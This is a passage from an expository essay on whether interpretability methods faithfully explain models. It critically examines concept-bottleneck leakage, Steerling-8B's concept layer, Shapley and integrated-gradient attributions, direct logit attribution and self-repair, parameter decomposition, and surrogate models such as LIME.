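| CUB: species of bird | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2: type of animal | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the named concepts support only about 25% to 30% accuracy, so the standard model's near-perfect results must have come mostly from information that its explanation leaves out. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably see the loss of accuracy as a sign that the remedy works, since the high accuracy depended on the leaked information.

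The remedy barely reduced leakage on the photographs in CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images. Low measured leakage also doesn't guarantee that the answers depend mainly on the concepts. At the gentlest setting on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5% but accuracy was still 100%, so information from outside the concepts must still have determined most of the answers.

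### In defence of leakage

The obvious response is that nobody wants a model that is right a quarter of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks "scales", for example, unless it gets the missing information some other way. On this view, leakage is necessary, and it is benign if it meets two conditions. Let $C$ be the true concepts, $X$ the input, $Y$ the answer and $R$ the part of the model's representation that holds the extra information. The first condition, sufficiency, is

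$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

which means that $R$ contains everything relevant in the input that the concepts miss. The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in the component that a user changes when correcting it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the task after setting every concept to its true value.

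The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of 112 concepts. A leaky model, which had 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The leaky model predicted the concepts about as well as the non-leaky one, and correcting those predictions improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

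This is good evidence that a model can use its concepts sensibly despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. The leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points came with 500 unnamed units, and hundreds of small weights can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either. That argument seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with identifying the bird's species. If the head uses only the listed concepts, they include everything it based its prediction on, even if they are too few to determine the species.

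*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, refutes the earlier claim that leakage meeting the two conditions is safe for corrections. It proves that correcting concepts can do arbitrarily great harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This is because a correction changes the concept score but not the extra information. For example, an unlabelled unit might flag cases where a concept score is wrong, and the head might reverse the score whenever the flag is on. If a user corrects the score, the flag stays on and the head reverses the correct value.

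Users are also unlikely to check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on bird photographs. They built 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a second term, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced that share to 51.4%.

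These percentages make the harm sound larger than it was. Average loss rose along the way by at most about 0.005 with the first term alone and 0.0004 with both, and the models' accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. The proof matters more than the size of these effects because it shows that the two conditions can't guarantee that a correction helps, so someone has to test the corrections that people will make.

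### Steerling-8B: a language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B applies these ideas to text generation. It is a language model with eight billion parameters from the Guide Labs team, whose conditions for a sound argument appeared earlier. As a diffusion model, it learns by filling in masked tokens and can fill several positions at once. Its average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

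In an ordinary language model, the final vector $h$ goes straight to the output step, which computes the logit of each token $y$ as $h \cdot W_y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$. There are 33,732 named concepts. The vectors $U_j$ belong to a larger set of concepts that the model discovers during training and that have no names in advance. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. Because the output step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

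$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i (K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j (U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

If a concept has an activation of 0.6 and $K_i \cdot W_y$ is 2, the concept adds 1.2 to the logit. Halving the activation lowers the logit by 0.6 if the other terms stay the same.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises against it. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and the less helpful "Small Number Representations". These are mostly topics, and they would fit bad investment advice about as well as good advice. The user therefore learns little from them about why the model recommended diversifying.

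The sum is also exact by definition. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. Everything in $h$ still reaches the output, so this is not a bottleneck in the strict sense. The Guide Labs team warns that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition exact but "practically vacuous". To discourage this, the team randomly drops the residual during training and trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version that sent only the named and discovered parts to the output.

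How much the explanation covers therefore depends on the size of each part. The Guide Labs team measures the share that passes through concepts as

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

and reports that it rises as models train with more compute. This is encouraging, but the measure counts named and discovered concepts together. If the named part contributed 1 to a logit, the discovered part 8 and the residual 1, the share would be 90%, although named concepts accounted for only a tenth. The absolute values can mislead too. With contributions of +10, −10 and +2, the share is 91%, yet the concepts cancel out and the logit equals the residual. A reader who wants to know what the names explain needs the three contributions separately, with their signs.

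### Steering, and what comes before the concepts

Because the concept vectors are part of the model, the team can use them to steer the model's writing. To promote a concept, they add its vector to the model's internal state at every layer from a chosen point onwards. They adjust the strength of each vector so that its largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept.

Steering tests show that the vectors affect the output, sometimes in ways their names don't suggest. When the team subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, the logits of words such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" fell as intended, but the logits of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" rose. The team now applies a filter so that suppression only lowers logits, but the vector still has those side effects when the model uses it normally. Ismail and colleagues also present examples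 in which suppressing a concept removed unwanted content. This is useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't show how much the concept contributed to text the model wrote without steering.

The exact formula doesn't predict the full effect of steering either, because it covers a change to an activation in the concept layer while the residual stays fixed. Steering, which is the intervention users would actually make, starts earlier. The change passes through further attention and MLP layers before it reaches the concepts, so its effect has to be measured.

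Those earlier layers also contain most of the model's parameters. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the team expects the same design to take up less than 1% of the largest models. The transformer that computes $h$ is as opaque as any other. If "Risk and Danger" is active, the concept layer can show how that concept affects the next token, but not how the model came to activate it. Ismail and colleagues partly address this by estimating which words in the prompt influence each activation, but these estimates leave out the steps between the words and the concept.

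### Do the labels make the names true?

An activation trained to match a label may still encode information beyond that label. Almudévar and colleagues raise this objection to concept bottlenecks, and it also applies to Steerling-8B.

The labels come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into concepts, which a language model then named. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. A language model rated the relevance of this labeller's choices on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

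The Guide Labs team tested the names with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, annotators first saw only the words most characteristic of the concept's passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second stage, for 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

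The names describe the labelled passages well, but the study can't show that they also describe the trained model's activations, because the team created the names before the model existed. A separate check comes closer by having a language model compare each concept's name with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. But this tests the concept's effect on the output, and an activation could promote the right words while responding to something other than the named concept in the input.

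The way the model learns the labels also leaves room for leakage. A label applies to a whole passage, and training treats the concept as present if at least one token activates it. The combined probability is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$. If one token has an activation of 0.99, the others can take almost any value at little cost. The pattern of activations could then carry extra information, much as a selector can encode a label in the position of an excerpt.

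To limit leakage, the team mainly relies on replacing the model's own activations with the true labels during part of training. Extra information in the activations is useless when they are replaced, so the output step has less opportunity to rely on it. The team replaces them every time at the start of training but less often later, and the incentive to leak returns. Another loss discourages overlap between the named and discovered concepts, but it targets only linear relationships and adjusts only the discovered concepts.

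The Guide Labs team tracks four measures of interpretability: how well the model detects concepts, how independent the named and discovered parts are, how much of the output passes through concepts, and how well the names match the promoted tokens. None of them captures what a named activation carries besides the named concept. The conditional measure from Makonnen and colleagues is designed to do this, but they tested it on small datasets, and applying it to more than 33,000 concepts and a whole vocabulary of possible answers would be far harder.

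## If the parts add up exactly to the output, do they show what the output depends on?

The contributions to a Steerling-8B logit add up exactly, and researchers can produce exact sums like this for almost any model. How much such a sum explains depends on whether the model itself works by adding.

A generalised additive model does. It gives every input its own curve and adds up the heights:

$$F(x) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

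A lender might have one curve for income and another for debt. To explain a score, the lender reads one height off each curve, and those heights are the whole computation. They also show what would change the score. A higher income moves it by exactly the rise or fall of the income curve, whatever the applicant's debt. (If the model then converts the score to a probability, this holds for the score before conversion.)

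Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced each curve with a small neural network that receives only one input. Their models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. Each network turns one number into another, so a graph can show its entire behaviour, even though its weights are no easier to read than any other network's.

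### Several sets of curves for the same data

Additive models have a weakness when inputs are correlated. Suppose that every applicant in a lender's records has savings $s$ equal to exactly half their income $i$. Then three different models give each of them the same score:

$$i \qquad\qquad 2s \qquad\qquad 3i - 4s$$

Of the three formulas, one ignores savings, one ignores income, and one penalises savings. We can't tell from the records which is right, but a new applicant with an income of 40 and no savings would score 40 under the first, 0 under the second and 120 under the third.

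Statisticians call the general problem concurvity, which occurs when some combination of the other inputs' curves can closely approximate a curve for one input. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) points out that a fitted model will then fit just as well if you add any set of curves that cancel out on the data. The paper proposes penalising correlation between the curves' outputs during training. According to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), the concern is decades old, and the penalty reportedly stabilises the curves with little loss of accuracy.

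The curves are still faithful, because a lender that uses the third model does lower scores for savings, as its curves show. But they are poor evidence about which borrowers repay, and retraining on similar data could reverse the reasons that applicants receive. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a better ranking of the inputs can't solve this problem. If two equally good models rank income and savings in opposite orders, a single ranking for both models that orders every pair of inputs must be wrong about one of the models. A proof checker has verified the core proof, which takes four lines.

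### Imposing a sum on a model that does not add

Most models let their inputs interact, so they have no separate curves to read. Attribution methods divide the output among the inputs anyway. Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as an average applicant. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

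where $p$ is the number of inputs and $f(x_S)$ is the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from baseline to actual one at a time, records how much the output moves when $j$ switches, and averages over every possible order. SHAP, a popular version, also averages over many baselines.

Integrated gradients instead moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline and adds up the slope for each input along the way:

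$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With either method, the shares add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output and the baseline output, though for integrated gradients this requires the function to be reasonably smooth. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the shares show what the output depends on, though it is easy to assume that it does.

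Parts that add up exactly to the output may not show what it depends on. For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$ and $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, with the input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). $f$ is like a lender that approves only applicants with both a stable job and a guarantor, and $g$ is like a lender that gives half a point for each.

| | $f = x_1 x_2$ | $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
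| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradient of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after setting $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

For $f$, switching on $x_1$ first changes nothing, and switching it on second raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ along the straight line is $\alpha$, which also averages 1/2. For $g$, each input adds 1/2 in any order. An applicant with a job and a guarantor would get the same explanation from both lenders, but losing the job would lower the output by 1 with $f$ and by 1/2 with $g$.

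The second lender's model computes half a point for the job, but no step of $f$ computes 1/2, which comes only from the averaging rule. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions once a group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. For $f$, a score of 1 for the pair would be accurate, but it would not show that neither input is any use without the other.

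### Why complete attributions can fail completely

Removing an input is a large change, but people also use attributions to ask about small ones, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attributions may provide no information about the effects of such small changes.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that when a model happens to be a sum of one-input functions, each input's share depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both. Suppose a user has two hypotheses about how the output responds to input $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and chooses between them by looking at the attributions for that example. Let specificity be the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis across all models where it is true, and let sensitivity be the same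 for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who flips a coin and ignores the model scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on the fact that the attribution depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the example. Take a model with income as its only input, an applicant at 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Now consider two models:

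- Model A outputs 1 at an income of 0, falls to 0.8 at 0.8, and then rises in a straight line through 1 at an income of 1.
- Model B outputs 1 at an income of 0, rises to 1.2 at 0.8, and then falls in a straight line through 1 at an income of 1.

The attribution to income is 0 for both models. But a little more income would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, so a reader who took 0 to mean "income doesn't matter" would be wrong about both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always fix any behaviour near the applicant, change the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value, and do the same for the opposite behaviour. The theorem therefore requires a class of models flexible enough to include these altered functions, as ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline that extends beyond the applicant's neighbourhood.

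Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on trained networks, which may not resemble functions built to defeat them. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one of credit approvals) and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether the output rose or fell on average and whether it varied much, and checked how well the attributions predicted these results. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as taking the slope, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, where each input was a single pixel, no method did better than guessing.

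The theorem concerns worst cases, so it rules out a general guarantee but can't show how often attributions mislead in practice. The networks in the experiments were also small. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which all these methods recover exactly. It assumes that the user sees attributions for only one example and knows nothing else about the model. A user who knows more might do better, but the argument for trusting the attributions would then rest on that knowledge rather than on completeness.

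Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their result to a study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a cancer trial's eligibility rule had no effect on survival. This goes slightly beyond the theorem, which covers inputs that vary continuously, while an eligibility rule is either on or off. The inference also fails for on-off inputs. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals 1 when exactly one input is on. At (1, 1), both Shapley values are 0, because each input raises the output by 1 if it switches on first and lowers it by 1 if it switches on second. Yet turning off either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

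Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs and see how the output changes. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the user's question.

### The sum inside a transformer

Transformers have a sum built into their architecture, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A token's logit is the final total multiplied by that token's stored vector, so researchers can multiply each layer's output by the same vector to get its share of the logit. This is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an extension for attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, that divides each head's share among the earlier tokens it draws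 on. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this extension to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

One step between the total and the logit does not add. Before the multiplication, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. In the common version known as RMSNorm, this is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

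where $d$ is the length of the vector $h$. Every layer affects $\sigma$, so no layer has a share of the logit that is independent of the others. The usual solution is to freeze $\sigma$ at its value for the prompt in question. With $\tilde{W}_y$ as the token's stored vector, adjusted for the fixed weights of the normalisation step, the logit becomes

$$\ell_y = \frac{h_0 \cdot \tilde{W}_y}{\sigma} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a_l \cdot \tilde{W}_y}{\sigma} + \frac{m_l \cdot \tilde{W}_y}{\sigma}\right)$$

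The frozen version is exact for that prompt, as long as nothing changes. Suppose two parts contribute 6 and 2 before division by $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is 2. Their shares are 3 and 1, and the logit is 4. If removing the second part shrinks $\sigma$ to 1.6, the logit becomes 6/1.6 = 3.75, so removing that part lowers the logit by only 0.25, even though its share was 1.

These shares are more meaningful than the 1/2 that Shapley values assign in $x_1 x_2$, since the model actually computes and adds the vectors. However, each layer reads the running total before adding to it, so what a later layer writes depends on what earlier layers wrote. Some layers also delete earlier material. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies a small four-layer model in which some parts clear directions of the residual stream that earlier parts had set, apparently to free up space. If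 an early head adds 2 to a token's logit and a later one subtracts the same 2, direct logit attribution lists one large contribution for the token and another against it. A reader might conclude that the two heads provide competing evidence about the token, when the later head only removes what the earlier one wrote.

### Removing a part

Ablation is the obvious way to check whether a part's share of the sum matches its importance. It replaces the part's output with something uninformative, often the part's output on an unrelated prompt. The resulting change in the logit is the part's total effect. The part's share of the sum is only its direct effect, which excludes its effects through later layers.

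*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared these two measures in a language model with seven billion parameters, using prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The researchers expected the effect of ablating a layer to be larger than the layer's direct contribution, because ablation should remove that contribution and also damage the later layers that rely on the layer. For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the last layers.

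This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads, though they concede that the compensation is usually only partial. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

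Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when removing single attention heads, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers.

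Self-repair also varied widely, even for the same head. It could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that the model did better without the head. Some heads had sizeable direct effects that showed no clear relation to the effect of removing them. Researchers therefore can't recover each head's total effect by multiplying every share by the same correction factor.

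Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation step may account for about 30% of self-repair. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains, as in the example where 3 became 3.75. Normalisation, which researchers freeze to make the sum exact, is therefore one reason the sum fails to predict the effect of removing a head.

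"Repair" suggests that the model detects damage and responds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does nothing of the kind. On their account, a later unit $r$ responds to an ablation of strength $\lambda$ according to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

and the slope $\gamma_r$ is a fixed property of the unit that is also at work when nobody has removed anything. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds, here 0.3. Together they contribute 0.2. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reason to subtract, so the logit falls by 0.2, and it looks as though something has repaired the other 0.3. In four models from different families, 68 of the 81 later directions that they examined followed such a line. They tested only one kind of task, judging factual statements,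 so the finding may not extend to all the irregular cases in Rushing and Nanda's data.

If this account is right, the sum is correct, because the head does add 0.5 and the neuron does subtract 0.3. But the list of contributions doesn't show that the neuron subtracts because of the head, and we need to know that to understand what the output depends on.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original output, so ablation does not give a single correct measure of importance either. Rushing and Nanda tried an unrelated output, an average output and a vector of zeros. In a small model, replacing the output of one head in the last layer with zeros could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it, purely because the normalisation changed.

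### Splitting the weights

All the sums above divide up something that a model computes for one input. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights, which are the same for every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the idea. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights in a network, they look for components $P_c$ of the same length such that

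$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

The components should add up to the original weights, each component should be simple, and processing any one input should require as few of them as possible. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if the relevant weights lie in several layers.

Braun and colleagues call the first requirement "faithfulness". It is stricter than matching outputs, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. It also gives parameter decomposition an advantage over methods that use a stand-in model. A transcoder, for example, is a separate model trained to predict an MLP's output, and it may compute that output through steps that don't occur in the MLP. In parameter decomposition, the complete set of components is the original network itself. Any selection of components is also a possible setting of the network's weights, which researchers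 can run or edit directly.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and passes them through a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The requirement rules out the tempting explanation that this matrix consists of five components, each passing along one feature. If the five features point in evenly spaced directions, those components add up to 2.5 times the matrix. Their method instead found two components that act together on nearly every input, which is correct because the matrix acts on all the features in the same way.

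### What the sum of weights leaves undecided

Requiring the components to add up to the weights is still a weak constraint by itself, since a weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3 or 100 − 95. The newest version of the method makes the sum exact much as Steerling-8B does, by including a leftover term equal to whatever the other components miss. Which of the possible sums the method chooses therefore depends on its other requirements.

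*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how sparsity can go wrong. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a component that produces the right output for that text and label it as the only one the network needs there. They could then add one more component, labeled as never needed, so that the total exactly equals the network's weights. The network needs only one of these components per input, but together they amount to a lookup table that could be written without examining the network's internals.

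To exclude such cases, the methods since 2025 require that the network work even when unneeded components are only partly removed:

1. Break each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction.
2. Train a separate network to estimate the importance $g$ of each piece for each input, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its $g$ and 1, and require the weakened network to give nearly the same output as the original.
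4. Penalise high values of $g$, so that the network relies on as few pieces as possible.

The lookup table fails at step 3, because a component that belongs to one text would interfere with the output on another. Passing this test would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work for both prompts.

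The 2025 method chooses the multipliers at random, but its results on a toy network show that much still depends on the researchers' settings. The network had 50 neurons and learned to apply the same simple function to each of 100 inputs. The original method had split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per input, while the 2025 method found 50 pieces that act together as a single component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue that the original method went wrong because the setting for how many components could be active was badly chosen. But when they raised the sparsity penalty in their own method too far, it also split the matrix into roughly one piece per input. The poorer fit and a known answer help to identify this mistake in a toy network, but nobody knows the answer in advance for a language model.

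The sparsity requirement also relies on Bushnaq and colleagues' assumption that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their test of simplicity is provisional, because they know of no principled measure of how simple a computation is. They limit each piece to one direction in and one direction out, and penalise pieces that the network needs too often.

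### Results on a language model

Their 2026 method, VPD, searches for the most damaging multipliers instead of relying only on random ones. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table compares the original model with versions that run only some of the pieces. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column gives the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

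| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The guarantee applies to the full sum, including the leftover term, and that sum is identical to the original model. An explanation uses only the few pieces that matter for a given prompt. A model made of those pieces performs about as well as the original did 12% of the way through its training, so the explanation has a gap in coverage, though an unusually well-measured one.

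The search for damaging combinations revealed a more serious problem. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the weakened model's predictions moved from the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Weakening supposedly unimportant pieces in certain combinations can therefore change the output completely. They reply that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because an extensive search can add up many tiny, meaningless effects, and that the model should be judged on whether it withstands the changes people would actually make. This is reasonable for someone planning a particular edit. But an explanation that calls a piece "unimportant" is then correct only for some combinations of changes, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

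Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon, changing what it writes so that the model would predict the letter "o" next. This worked, which is direct evidence that the piece does roughly what its label describes. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately picked a favourable case. A list of important pieces also isn't a full account of the computation. They traced how strongly pieces influence one another, but the resulting attribution graphs can't reproduce the output without the original model.

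When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. One obstacle is the amount of compute it needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces this by decomposing only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs, such as code for styling web pages, and assigning everything else to a large catch-all component. The components can still add up to the original weights, but most of the network may be in the catch-all component, which nobody has explained.

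## What does a simpler model fitted to the original tell us about the original?

In parameter decomposition, the pieces add up to the original network. A more common approach is to train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to copy the original's outputs. The scorecard that the bank's staff fitted to past decisions in the earlier loan example is a surrogate.

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls surrogates "models of models". In the sciences, simple and detailed models usually describe the same phenomenon, but a surrogate describes another model. Páez argues that readable surrogates, such as rule lists and small decision trees, help people understand what the original computes but contain no information about how it does so. This understanding can still help a doctor or a judge learn roughly what a model can do and when to trust it.

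### Fidelity is an average

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate $g$ copies the outputs of an original $f$. For models that output a number, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{x \sim D}\big(f(x)\big)}$$

where $D$ is the collection of inputs on which someone compares the two models. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always outputs the average of $f$ scores 0. For models that output a category, people often use the share of inputs on which the two agree.

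The choice of $D$ can change both the surrogate and its fidelity. Suppose the original outputs $x^2$ and the surrogate must be a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - 1/6$, and its fidelity is 0.94. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, and its fidelity is 0. At $x = -1$, the first line gives about −1.17, but the original outputs 1.

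Eshbaugh found a milder version of this with California house prices. He trained both the network and its linear surrogate on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, where fidelity was about 0.65. Fidelity fell to 0.29 for the poorest tenth and was about 0.65 again for the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range, but better than the network for the richest tenth. Fidelity therefore doesn't show whether the original still works well, even on inputs where the surrogate matches it as closely as before.

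### LIME and rules that cannot misfire

A simple model can match the original more closely if it only has to copy it near the case being explained. LIME, a widely used method, fits a separate surrogate for each decision. It makes many altered versions of the input, runs the original model on them and fits the surrogate to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the input.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* compares LIME with the partial rules mentioned earlier, which produced no false positives on three credit datasets. Each explanation was a set of conditions, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The paper treated each explanation for a denial as a prediction that anyone else who met its conditions would also be denied. The false positive rate was the share of people the model had not denied who nevertheless met the conditions of such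 an explanation. With LIME, it was 19.78% on credit data from the company FICO, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a third set of loans.

The test put LIME at a disadvantage by applying the conditions to everyone who met them, when LIME aims to be right only near one applicant. It also favored the rules, because the model, unlike a neural network, was itself a set of if-then rules that an explanation could copy. An explanation counted as faithful if it contained every condition of a rule that the applicant had triggered. If the model denies everyone with an income below $5,000, for example, everyone who meets the two conditions above is certain to be denied.

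Even an explanation with no false positives can mislead. In this example, the explanation includes a condition on age, which the model doesn't use. The method adds such conditions on purpose, to make a lender's rules harder for outsiders to reconstruct. A 20-year-old who received this explanation might wait a year, apply again with the same income, and be denied again. The explanation correctly identifies a group of people who will all be denied, but not which of their characteristics the model uses.

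### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers simplify one part of a network and keep the rest, which should make a stand-in closer to the original than a model built from scratch. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such stand-ins still match the original on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To close each bracket with the right type, the model had to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

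The second attention layer did this by comparing vectors at different positions. Friedman and colleagues compressed these vectors to as few as four dimensions. On sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original every time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalised poorly.

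Another simplification led to the opposite error. The original model put most of its attention on one position and spread the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues simplified it by putting all the attention on that one position. The simplified model matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better.

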